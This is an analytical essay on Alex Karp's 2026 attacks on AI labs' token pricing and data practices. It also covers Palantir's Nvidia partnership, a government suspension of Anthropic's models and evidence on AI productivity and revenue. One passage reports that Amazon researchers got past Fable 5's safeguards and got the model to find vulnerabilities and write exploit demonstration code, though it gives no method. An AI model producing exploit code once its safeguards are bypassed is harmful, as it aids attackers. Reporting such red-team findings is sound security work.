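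This reasonably describes what a model needs around it, and the permissions and staged actions in Palantir's ontology are one way to supply it, but it doesn't show that only Palantir can. The labs had just set up companies to do the same work. Karp called that effort "a complete farce" and said the people involved solve the simplest problems to sell tokens. Business Insider's *Palantir CEO says AI companies 'don't understand how unlikeable they are'* (2026) identified his target as the OpenAI Deployment Company, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. OpenAI had announced the company only a month earlier, so there was very little work to judge it by.

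Karp was warmer about the people who run the labs. He said his conversations with Altman and Amodei were some of the most interesting of his business life. When Eisen asked whether Anthropic was friend or foe, he wouldn't choose, and said, without giving examples, that most of what Anthropic talks about in public runs on Palantir.

He also raised nationalisation again. In March he had threatened Silicon Valley with it over jobs and the industry's reluctance to serve the military, but this time he left the military out of his argument. He said AI would make the country richer, but that the gains would go disproportionately to people who were already wealthy while many others had to retrain, and that Americans were too busy arguing along party lines to deal with it. He said he had been telling people for six months that "nationalization is coming", but didn't say what the government would take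 over, or how.

### The government withdraws Anthropic's best models

Two days later the government did intervene, though with export controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

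At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring every foreign national from both models. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

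The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the company tested other models on the same material, weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

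The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day of Karp's second CNBC interview, with an extra filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

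Few businesses can have come to rely on Fable 5 in the three days before it was withdrawn, so the immediate damage was probably small. The worrying part was that customers lost a product within hours because of an order they had no part in. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The main lesson in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* was that there was no set process for approving models.

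Moving to OpenAI's newest model was not a reliable alternative either. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Businesses had now seen the government cut off a supplier, four months after the Pentagon had feared that a supplier might cut it off. Palantir couldn't have kept Fable 5 running for anyone, but a company whose software works with several models can switch to another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in a post on 14 June that a company should be able to switch out a model, The Stack reported. An open-weight model on a customer's own machines offers more protection, since no supplier can switch it off. Axios called the blocked access, on top of the turn to Chinese models, a "double whammy" for the American labs.

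### What was new in July

Karp's remarks in June were about cost, usefulness and the labs' indifference to their customers. He did not accuse the labs of taking a customer's data or know-how anywhere in the full CNBC interview of 10 June, and Bratton's account of the customer event includes no such accusation.

He came closest to alleging theft when describing Palantir's own products. He told Eisen that companies often have to keep some software on their own premises "to maintain the sovereignty of your own data", and he explained how Palantir controls who may see each part of a dataset. At AIPCon he said that Palantir's customers "own the means of production". In these remarks he implied that control matters, but he didn't accuse anyone of stealing. When he complained about copying in June, he meant copying of Palantir. "Everyone's copying us," he told Bratton, and asked her to quote him.

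On 1 July, Karp cast the AI labs' customers as victims. Tom's Hardware reported that he accused the labs of siphoning off businesses' valuable information. That accusation became the centre of his attack, though he also complained about worthless tokens.

Two developments may have encouraged the shift. The day before the June interview, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic admitted that the rule carried "real costs for us with customers". Keeping data isn't the same as training on it, but the rule gave businesses a new reason to ask what a lab stores. By July Palantir also had a new product to promote with Nvidia, the Sovereign AI OS Architecture, whose appeal is that customers keep control.

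Nadella made a related argument in a blog post that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described in late July, warning that customers pay for AI twice, once in tokens and again in the proprietary data they feed to the models. Microsoft, like Palantir, was promoting its own alternative.

The new accusation was also harder for the labs to answer with a discount, because a lower bill would do little to reassure customers who believed that a lab was learning their business. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut prices for two of its three GPT-5.6 models at the end of July.

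## What Karp said on CNBC on 1 July 2026

Karp went on CNBC to promote a product that Palantir and Nvidia had announced on Monday 29 June. Palantir would adapt Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models for US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. On Tuesday Palantir published a nine-point post on "AI sovereignty", its term for an institution's control over its own data, models, weights and computing. Much of what Karp said on Wednesday repeated the post's argument in angrier words.

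### The Nvidia partnership

Government agencies do some of their most sensitive work on air-gapped networks, which are not connected to outside networks. Palantir had hosted Claude for classified work under its 2024 partnership with Anthropic, but Anthropic kept the weights and decided what went into each new version.

Palantir can copy Nemotron's weights onto Nvidia machines inside the closed network and then change the weights. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* explains that the models run with software Palantir already sells: AIP, Foundry, the ontology and Apollo, which installs and updates programs on customers' systems.

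Some of the adaptation does not change the model's weights. Engineers build what Nvidia calls a harness, the software around a model that controls which records, instructions and tools it gets for a job. The agency authorises the data the system may use, and its staff can later audit what happened.

The rest is further training, which does change the weights. A food safety agency, for instance, could train Nemotron on years of its own inspection reports, until the model drafts new ones in the agency's format and ranks problems roughly as its inspectors would. The inspectors' corrections to those drafts can then go into the next round of training, and none of this has to leave the agency's network. Nvidia calls the loop a "data flywheel". It depends heavily on the quality of the corrections, because inspectors who approve drafts without reading them will train the model on its own mistakes.

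According to Nvidia, the agency keeps "full ownership of the resulting models", including the weights that encode its operational knowledge. Analysts at theCUBE Research judged that the arrangement passed their test for keeping data on the customer's premises. They also pointed out that a customer who controls the system has to deal with its failures at any hour.

Owning the weights is worth a little less than it sounds, because trained weights belong to one version of one model. When Nvidia releases a better Nemotron, the agency will have to train that one too, and for this it needs its old records and corrections more than its old weights. Nadella, in a June post quoted by The Stack, used the phrase "company veteran" for the expertise that should survive such a switch. An agency that left Palantir would keep its weights, but it would need other software to feed data to the model and carry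 out the model's proposals.

The offering also depends on how good the models are. Nvidia wrote that strong open models with the right harness can deliver "frontier capabilities", but gave no test results. The claim seems plausible for narrow, repetitive work on which an agency has thousands of past examples, but less so for open-ended work such as planning or research. Nvidia also said that about two-thirds of companies already use open models. It has a commercial interest in promoting them, since it sells the chips they run on and a software suite for companies that deploy them.

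### Nine points on AI sovereignty

Palantir published its post on X on Tuesday 30 June, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money*. The consultancy Artefact also dates it to the day before the interview. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Palantir CEO Slams OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Token Economy* describes the post and the interview as simultaneous, but Quartz, reporting on the day of the interview, already called the post "recently published". The earlier date is almost certainly right, so Karp's argument was already in writing before he gave the interview.

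These are the nine points, mostly in paraphrase:

1. An institution's AI sovereignty "dictates" its future. Sovereignty is "the precondition for choice", and an institution that gives it up lets others choose, probably for their own gain.
2. "Data retention is your treasure." An institution that hands over its data loses its current advantage and the raw material for the next one.
3. Tokenmaxxing distorts an institution's sense of value. It rewards throwaway scripts over solid software and brings "the addictive feeling of false progress".
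4. "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate." Weights trained on an institution's own records hold its memory in distilled form, and its alpha goes wherever they go.
5. Sovereignty and alpha don't conflict. With the right architecture, an institution can keep its unwritten know-how and build on it.
6. Institutions shouldn't politicise technical sovereignty, because they end up with a false version of it and lose real control.
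7. Expertise is a matter of survival. If politics decides which technology to buy, persuasive people win over people who are correct.
8. Institutions should learn from those that deliver under pressure and have something to lose, and not from those with the best slides.
9. A history of being right is the only reliable sign that someone will be right in future.

In the second point, "retention" means that the customer keeps its data, whereas in a lab's contract it usually means that the lab stores the customer's data.

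The first five points are about buying from the labs. Palantir wrote of them, "There is a reason why those selling tokens refuse to charge based on value." Karp asked much the same question on television the next day.

The last four points are about choosing a supplier, and they seem to answer different critics. The Next Web pointed out that European governments have used the word "sovereignty" against Palantir itself. A French intelligence service replaced Palantir's software with a French product, and the German military has avoided the company. According to The Stack, Palantir responds to such worries by saying that it wins contracts on merit and uses open data standards. Points six and seven make the same case in general terms, by warning against buyers who choose technology for political reasons. Points eight and nine describe how Palantir sees itself as a company, though the ninth is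 awkward for an offering it had announced the day before.

### The loss of trust

Karp spoke with the hosts of CNBC's *Squawk Box*, including Becky Quick, and with Seema Mody, who covers Palantir for the network. The interview ran for about 20 minutes. CNBC put the first seven and a half on YouTube, and nearly all the lines that news outlets quoted come from that clip. The transcript, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'*, is machine-generated and contains some obvious mishearings, but both Quartz and PC Gamer's *Something has gone completely wrong* quote most of the important lines in nearly the same words.

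The hosts asked first about the Nvidia deal. Karp said he would try to be "more adult" than usual out of respect for Nvidia and Jensen Huang. He said the deal came about because customers wanted to know who controls the models, the weights and the value of their business. He said that calling Palantir's clients unhappy with the frontier labs was like calling him welcome at the Berkeley faculty, and described "a level of discomfort and loss of trust".

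When asked to explain, Karp described the ontology as the layer that makes a language model "safe and useful and precise". He said it makes the model safe partly by stopping it from "caching your data and replicating your business". He then said that he enjoyed debating Dario Amodei in private and was not "throwing shade" at him or Sam Altman, but that "something has gone completely wrong" with how the labs' products were sold. Speaking as an American business, he said he would waste time on tokens, and "I'm going to get no value and they're going to get my IP".

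A host told him this did sound like shade. "This is reporting," Karp answered, then added almost at once, "I'm profiting from this, right?"

He then credited Palantir's forward deployed engineers (FDEs), who he said critics used to dismiss as a services business. (The transcript has "PhDs", probably a mishearing of "FDEs".) He said private companies had the same trust issues with the labs as soldiers did. The companies wanted control over their computing, models, data and alpha, and to know that they "own the means of production", a phrase he had also used with Palantir's customers on 4 June.

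According to the transcript, Karp said they didn't want "some fake deploy code" that transfers their alpha to a third party. He may well have said "DeployCo", meaning the OpenAI Deployment Company, which he had called a farce three weeks earlier.

Karp said trust would return when everyone could ask and answer some basic questions: "Who owns the data? Where is it cached? Are the prompts secure?" He also wanted customers to ask whether any of it was going to the lab. These are sensible questions for any buyer, and a lab can answer them in a contract. They also apply to Palantir whenever its software sends a customer's records to another company's model.

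### The price of tokens

On pricing, Karp said that if he could make a customer $1 billion tomorrow, he would offer to do it and ask for 30%. "Why are they charging for tokens if it's so valuable?" he asked.

Karp inferred from how the labs charge that they don't believe in the value of their product. The inference is weak, because sellers of general-purpose goods rarely know what each buyer does with them. Fortune (2026) compared tokens to electricity, which utilities sell by the unit whatever the customer uses it for. A lab that took 30% of a customer's gains would also have to look closely at that customer's business to measure them, which is what Karp said customers feared.

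A host then asked how quickly Palantir's open model could compete with frontier models. Karp said his view was "obviously slightly true, but slightly self-centered" and that the value comes from the model, the application layer and computing power together. He said the labs grow while losing money because customers refuse to pay what the models cost. The two parts of the industry that generate cash, he said, are the application layer, which Palantir sells, and compute, which Nvidia sells.

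Axios reported that Karp accused the labs of charging too much, but here he said they charge less than their costs. Both can be true only if a token is worth less to the buyer than it costs the lab to produce. That would be a far more serious problem for the labs than angry customers, but nobody at the table discussed it before Karp moved on.

He then said that a customer's true cost includes what it loses, "meaning the value of your business". Suppose a manufacturer saves $2 million a year by planning its shipments with a lab's model, but its competitors learn its methods through that model and take $3 million of its profit. The manufacturer is $1 million worse off, and cheaper tokens would hardly have helped. The arithmetic works only if the know-how does leak, and Karp offered no example of that in the clip.

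Karp said Palantir could avoid the danger by taking an open model and making it perform as well as a frontier model, for classified or ordinary work, while the customer controls the weights. His claim went further than the announcement two days earlier, in which Nvidia's main examples were government agencies.

Karp then made his largest concession, that "you could do this with a frontier closed model too", provided the lab answered the customer's questions, including "Are you keeping the data?" and "Are you going to enter our business?" He could hardly have said otherwise while Palantir was selling access to Claude and GPT. The concession makes his position more moderate than most of the coverage suggested, because by his account a customer doesn't have to leave OpenAI or Anthropic to be safe.

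A lab can settle the first of those questions by agreeing to delete what it receives. The second is harder, because a lab that never stored a prompt could still sell a product that competes with its customer's, using only public information and a good model.

### The battlefield

Karp then turned to the Pentagon. He asked who gets to control the weights when the Department of War requests an application from a company. He said that leaving the American battlefield to "the consensus view in Silicon Valley" would be "effing insane".

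Karp was returning to the argument over Anthropic's two limits on military use, and the Nvidia deal offers something new on this point. If the Pentagon owns a trained version of Nemotron, it can decide how to use it, including in raids, without a supplier's approval. People who think Anthropic was right to insist on its limits will see this as the deal's main drawback.

In the transcript, Karp applies the phrase "effing insane" only to outsourcing the battlefield. But in the headline of *Something has gone completely wrong* (Moore, 2026), he applies it to the whole AI industry, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attached it to the labs' token-based business models.

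### "Livid"

Karp said many executives agreed with him but wouldn't speak in public, so the job fell to "the neurodivergent, crazy person that apparently is on drugs". He meant himself, and added that drugs were the one thing he didn't do. SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026) reported this as an allegation that Silicon Valley's "nerds" were on drugs, but Karp's next words were "So that's my role".

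Most reports led with what Karp said next. He said that at every business he deals with, "these people are livid", and he began to speak as one of them: "I am paying for tokens that create no value." According to the transcript, he said the labs "are stealing the weights in alpha of my business". Tom's Hardware has "weights and alpha", which is surely what he said. PC Gamer misheard "alpha" and printed "the alphabet business" where Karp was talking about the alpha of a business.

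His mention of weights makes more sense beside the fourth point of Palantir's post. A company can sometimes pay a lab to train a closed model further on the company's own examples. The resulting weights contain some of the company's know-how, and the lab holds them. The company might feel robbed when it finds it can't take the model elsewhere. But it agreed to this when it chose a closed model, so "stealing" is the wrong word.

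Almost without pausing, Karp added that the labs were "creating a wealth tax that does not help the poor". SiliconANGLE took the tax to mean the high prices that businesses pay for AI. He more likely meant a real tax, because he said that it would start with billionaires, that everyone at the table would end up paying it and that its only purpose was "to punish us". The wealth tax looks like another version of the nationalisation he had predicted in June, except that here the labs' conduct angers the public and rich people in general pay.

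He blamed all this on models that the labs had "irresponsibly oversold". According to Karp, the labs' sales pitch is that the technology is dangerous for everyone, "which is why I can give it to all your adversaries" but not to the Department of War. He also argued that a business can't use the technology safely if its alpha might pass to the model tomorrow.

The part about the military fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, whose agreement with the Pentagon dated from February. The part about adversaries is harder to match to either company, because Karp named no lab that had supplied an adversary, and the government had only just lifted an order barring all foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models.

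Quick told him that he sounded pretty angry. Karp said no: he was "the voice of American business that is being channeled through me".

### The rest of the interview

Reporters quoted far less of the remaining 12 minutes or so. Karp urged the hosts to call a chief executive or two and ask, and predicted that "they're twice as livid as me", according to PC Gamer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that he also warned the industry not to underestimate how fast China was building AI models. According to The Stack, he finished by saying he felt he was about to get kicked out of the room, then asked whether they were off camera.

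SiliconANGLE said Karp had gone into "meltdown mode", while The Stack described him as fairly sober and extremely self-serving. The Stack's description seems more accurate, because Palantir had published the substance of the attack in a post the day before. On CNBC, Karp added the swearing and the references to drugs and a wealth tax.

### Karp's claims and his customers' claims

Karp insisted that he was reporting what customers had told him. This is true of his two most quoted accusations, but not of everything he said:

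| Claim | Whose claim it was |
|---|---|
| The tokens create no value | Customers', as Karp relayed it |
| The labs are stealing weights and alpha | Customers', as Karp relayed it |
| A business that uses a lab's model risks transferring its alpha | Karp's own |
| The labs would ask for a share of the gains if their models were so valuable | Karp's own |
| The labs have irresponsibly oversold their models | Karp's own |
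| Palantir can bring an open model level with a frontier model | Karp's own |
| A closed model can be safe if the lab answers the customer's questions | Karp's own |

Karp mostly described the loss of know-how as a risk when speaking for himself, and as theft when speaking as his customers. He didn't always separate the two. He began the "livid" passage in the voice of an unnamed executive but was plainly speaking for himself by the time he told the hosts that they would all be paying a wealth tax. He also never said that his customers might be exaggerating, so it would be generous to treat him as a neutral messenger.

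Reporters attributed these criticisms differently. Axios wrote that chief executives were telling Karp privately that they got "no value" from AI tools, and Quartz also attributed the complaint to executives in private conversations. In its headline, Tom's Hardware attributed the claim that AI companies are stealing customers' data to Karp himself, but the complaint about worthless tokens to livid businesses.

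Karp's claim is harder to test than the one a reader might infer from the boldest headlines, that the labs deliver no value to anyone. One satisfied customer would refute that, but Karp named none of the businesses he described and said that many of them wouldn't speak in public. He also spoke for "every single enterprise in this country" and, a few seconds later, for every one he deals with, though he could know only about the second group.

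### Palantir's shares that day

Palantir's shares closed at $125.62 on 1 July, up 7.7% from the day before, according to StockStory's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026). The widely repeated figure of about 9% refers to the afternoon, when the shares were at one point up 9.3%.

There was too much other news that day to conclude, as Artefact did, that the rise was a sign that the market agreed with Karp's diagnosis. StockStory didn't mention the interview. It attributed the gain to the Nvidia partnership, an Army contract for Foundry, a larger agreement with the airline Surf Air Mobility, and a financial disclosure showing that President Trump owned at least $1 million of Palantir shares and had recently bought more. An analyst at the investment bank Guggenheim had also upgraded Salesforce and ServiceNow, arguing that fear of AI had pushed software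 shares too low.

CNBC's host introduced Karp by noting that Palantir's shares were up again that morning and had gained almost 6% since the start of the week.

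## Whether businesses get value from the tokens they buy

Karp claims that tokens do nothing useful, that many customers see no return on them, and that the labs charge by the token because they doubt their product. The evidence supports the claim about customers much better than the other two.

Karp doesn't seem to think the technology is useless. Axios reported that he also called Amodei a "historic figure" and said he had never seen anything like Anthropic's success.

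### Coding tools and output

Most of the good evidence comes from programming, where companies already record what each person produces. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a colleague reviews before merging them into the product. Researchers can count a programmer's pull requests before and after they start using an AI tool.

The largest early experiments tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that at first mainly suggested the next lines of code. Cui and colleagues ran randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that access to the tool raised completed tasks by 26% on average. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose by 13% to 22% at Microsoft but only by about 8% at Accenture. Junior developers gained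 the most, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

In a much smaller trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on problems in their own projects when they used AI, yet they reported that it had made them faster. The sample is tiny, and the tools were older than those businesses use now. But the developers' mistake is a reason to be cautious about any evidence based on how people feel about AI, including what executives tell Karp in private.

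Two studies from July 2026 cover the kind of agents that businesses were buying when Karp spoke. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April, as the company rolled out Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI. They estimated that engineers who took up either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted all four months, so it probably wasn't just a novelty effect. The engineers already had older Copilot products, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those.

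But Microsoft's engineers chose whether to use the agents rather than being assigned them at random. The busiest coders were more likely both to try Copilot CLI and to keep using it, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for those differences. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools.

The other study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed a mid-sized software firm for 28 months. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. The firm gave them Cursor and Claude Code with no limit on tokens. Using the firm's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the study compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI. Developers who never used AI served as the control group.

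Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, but company-wide output came close to doubling only in April 2026, the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and more of them were new features and bug fixes.

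Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that "more tokens means more slop", Tom's Hardware reported. At this company the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which counts against his claim. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more and more reviewers approved the code without comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the code than people did. Some slop may have got through that nobody had noticed yet.

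He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, so its gains are closer to an upper limit than an average. Even there, AI hardly helped with the oldest parts of the code. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers are confident that AI raised output but are unsure exactly how much.

These results are hard to combine into one number because researchers measure such different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the literature on coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity, of which a typical study uses five. It concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple conclusion that holds everywhere. Still, randomised trials and company records both show more finished work in many settings,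 which is enough to reject the claim that the tokens create nothing.

### From more code to more profit

None of these studies measured profit. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say outright that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers.

Whether the extra work is worth the money depends partly on how much the tokens cost. If a developer costs an employer $200,000 a year and uses the full $1,500 a month that Uber allows for coding agents, the tokens cost $18,000 a year. They pay for themselves if the developer produces 9% more. A 24% rise in pull requests would be enough, even if each extra one were worth only 40% as much as the usual kind. At the ratio Jensen Huang recommended in March, with $250,000 of tokens for an engineer on $500,000, the engineer would have to produce 50% more. A study by He and colleagues did find gains that large, but only after months of practice at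 a company well suited to AI.

The extra work may also be worth less than it looks. A sensible company does its most valuable projects first, so the features it adds with AI are probably ones it had ranked lower. Someone then has to review, sell and maintain them. Uber's Andrew Macdonald described this gap between output and value in May, when he said he couldn't connect more use of Claude Code to more useful features. Even if his engineers had been 24% faster, he might not have seen any effect on Uber's results.

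Surveys of companies support Karp more than the coding studies do. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Bain, a consultancy, asked nearly 1,000 companies what had happened after they invested in AI and summed up the answer as "the value didn't arrive". Around the same time, Altman told CNBC that concern over AI's cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Bain has a reason to stress the problem, because it sells advice to these companies, and a reason to want customers to keep trying, because it is a partner in OpenAI's Deployment Company. A survey like this also records what companies believe they gained. Most of them have no comparison group, and the 16 open-source developers couldn't judge the effect even on their own work.

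Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, agreed on 7 July that many large companies weren't yet seeing enough return and were worried about token costs. But in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI pose to most businesses* (Kahn, 2026), he wrote that companies with such worries were not "chillaxing", to use Karp's word. He also wrote that some companies did report value, particularly in software development and customer service. He thought the others had often failed to pick the uses that mattered most to their business, or hadn't worked out how to redesign their work around the technology.

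Kahn's explanation has some historical support. Companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but He and colleagues cite research showing that these investments raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work, trained people and let lower-level staff make decisions. Their own case fits this pattern, since the order to double output did little on its own and the gains came as developers learned to use the tools. If this is right, some of the companies that told Bain the value hadn't arrived may have answered too early.

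Kahn's explanation is also convenient for the labs, because it lets them blame every failure on the customer. A company that has to rebuild its processes before a product pays off should count the rebuilding as part of the price. Karp can fairly say that Palantir's engineers do this rebuilding. His argument in June that "the implementation is where the value is" is close to Kahn's, and it fits the evidence better than his claim about worthless tokens.

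The evidence outside programming is thinner. In customer support, earlier studies cited by He and colleagues found that less experienced workers gained the most. In insurance, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, reports that PwC used Claude to cut an underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. PwC has an interest in such results because it sells Claude projects to clients. A faster process makes or saves the insurer money only if it brings in more business or takes fewer hours of work.

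### What customers kept buying

Customers' spending offers another test of Karp's claim. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, which began on the day of Karp's interview. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but customers, whom Karp had described as livid, still bought far more than before.

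Customers could have left fairly easily. Sacra attributes 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year to metered use and the rest to subscriptions. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many customers make no commitment beyond the current year. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic had earned in the previous three months. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue repeatable but "not necessarily contractual".

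Existing customers also spent much more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra, which means that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since cut back or left, were together spending about nine times as much. A few very large buyers may account for much of that growth, since Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue.

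OpenAI had published less by then. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote that its annualised revenue had apparently passed $30 billion, against $47 billion for Anthropic in May. The two figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic includes the share of sales that goes to the cloud companies reselling its models and OpenAI doesn't. Evans also wrote that companies were willing to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer for coding agents. That can only describe the heaviest users, because Uber's cap comes to $18,000 a year.

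Rising sales are good evidence that customers expect value but weaker evidence that they get it, as the spring's tokenmaxxing showed. Half the Fortune 500 pays Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, Fried reported, but less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses in the third quarter went to Anthropic. A company with $20 billion in yearly expenses could spend almost $20 million a year on Claude and still be below 0.1%. It could waste all of it for a year or two without its shareholders noticing, but it would also need to save only 0.1% of its expenses to get the money back.

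Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reported that some outside experts think many of these customers were querying Claude in bulk to train competing models. They presumably found the tokens valuable, but their spending doesn't help Anthropic show that ordinary businesses do.

Other customers were moving to cheaper models. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. By July, open models handled 29% of its traffic, according to *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Nolan that companies were leaving the labs' models for open ones to control costs and to better understand what they were building on. Axios reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had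 kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models, and that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek.

Vercel's figure overstates how much spending has moved to open models. If traffic means tokens, and open models cost a fifth as much per token, 29% of traffic is under 8% of spending. Developers who use a gateway can also switch models easily, which may not be true of a bank that has built Claude into its systems.

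All these companies were still buying tokens or running a model to produce their own. Cursor built its latest model on top of Kimi because coding tokens are the core of its product and it wanted to pay less for them. The switch shows that, for a good deal of work, the best closed model isn't worth the extra cost.

Cheap closed models benefit from this too. In mid-August, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a gateway similar to Vercel's, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to Sacra. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%.

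Enterprise customers were still paying Anthropic's higher prices in late July despite the backlash over cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

Businesses complained about cost even though tokens were quickly getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In one example, the cost per question of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test was about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than a year and a half later it was about 0.04 cents, a drop by a factor of about 750 and much steeper than Epoch's average.

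The labs' list prices moved less than this. At the end of July OpenAI cut Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the mid-range Terra by 20%, to $2 and $12, and did not change the price of Sol, its top GPT-5.6 model, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Anthropic cancelled a price rise planned for 1 September that would have taken Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The price of its best generally available model fell from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2.

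Epoch's figure applies to customers who are content with last year's quality. Someone who solved a problem with the best model of January 2025 can now solve it for almost nothing. But businesses mostly want the newest model for their hardest work, and the price of the top models has fallen by a fifth rather than by a factor of 13.

They also ask for much more. A company's bill is the price per token times the tokens per job times the number of jobs. On Fable 5.2, a one-page summary costs 4.4 cents before any reasoning tokens, and a 20-call agent job costs about 99 cents with caching, roughly 22 times as much. If the price per token fell by a factor of 13, a company that replaced each summary with an agent job would still pay about 70% more. Employees who have agents will also usually start more jobs, because each one takes less of their time.

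Anthropic's accounts show the same thing. Its revenue grew by 47%, or $5.4 billion, between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million, Nolan reported. Without those reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

Neither a rising bill nor a falling token price shows whether a company is getting a good deal. Info-Tech advises customers to send each step of a process to the cheapest model that does it well enough, then track the cost of each completed result. Unlike a price per token, that cost is something a finance department can compare with the benefit. Few of the companies that complained in the spring seem to have had such a figure.

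### Karp's offer of 30%

Karp said on CNBC that if he could make a customer $1 billion, he would ask for 30% of it. He presented this as what a confident seller does.

Suppose instead that the customer earns the same $1 billion by running a million of those 20-call agent jobs on Fable 5.2. The metered bill doesn't depend on how the project turns out, while Karp's share does:

| Customer's gain | Karp's 30% | Metered bill with caching | Metered bill without caching |
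|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $300 million | $0.99 million | $5.04 million |
| $100 million | $30 million | $0.99 million | $5.04 million |
| $10 million | $3 million | $0.99 million | $5.04 million |
| $2 million | $0.6 million | $0.99 million | $5.04 million |
| Nothing | Nothing | $0.99 million | $5.04 million |

With caching, paying by the token is cheaper than paying Karp's 30% whenever the gain is above $3.3 million. Karp's 30% would presumably also cover the engineers who make the system work, which the token price does not. But a customer that spent $50 million on its own engineers would still pay less than a fifth of what Karp would charge for the $1 billion gain.

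Karp has a point in the bottom two rows, where the customer gains little or nothing. That customer does better by sharing the gain with the seller than by paying per token, because it then pays little or nothing. Paying per token leaves all the risk with the customer, and the executives who told Karp they were getting no value had presumably paid more than they gained. A seller who takes the risk instead gives the buyer some information about how well the product works.

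The lack of such an offer is much weaker evidence, because the labs have good reasons not to make one. If a lab let customers choose between paying per token and paying a share of their gains, those who expected a large gain would pay per token and those who doubted their own projects would pay a share, so the lab would earn the least from the customers it helped most.

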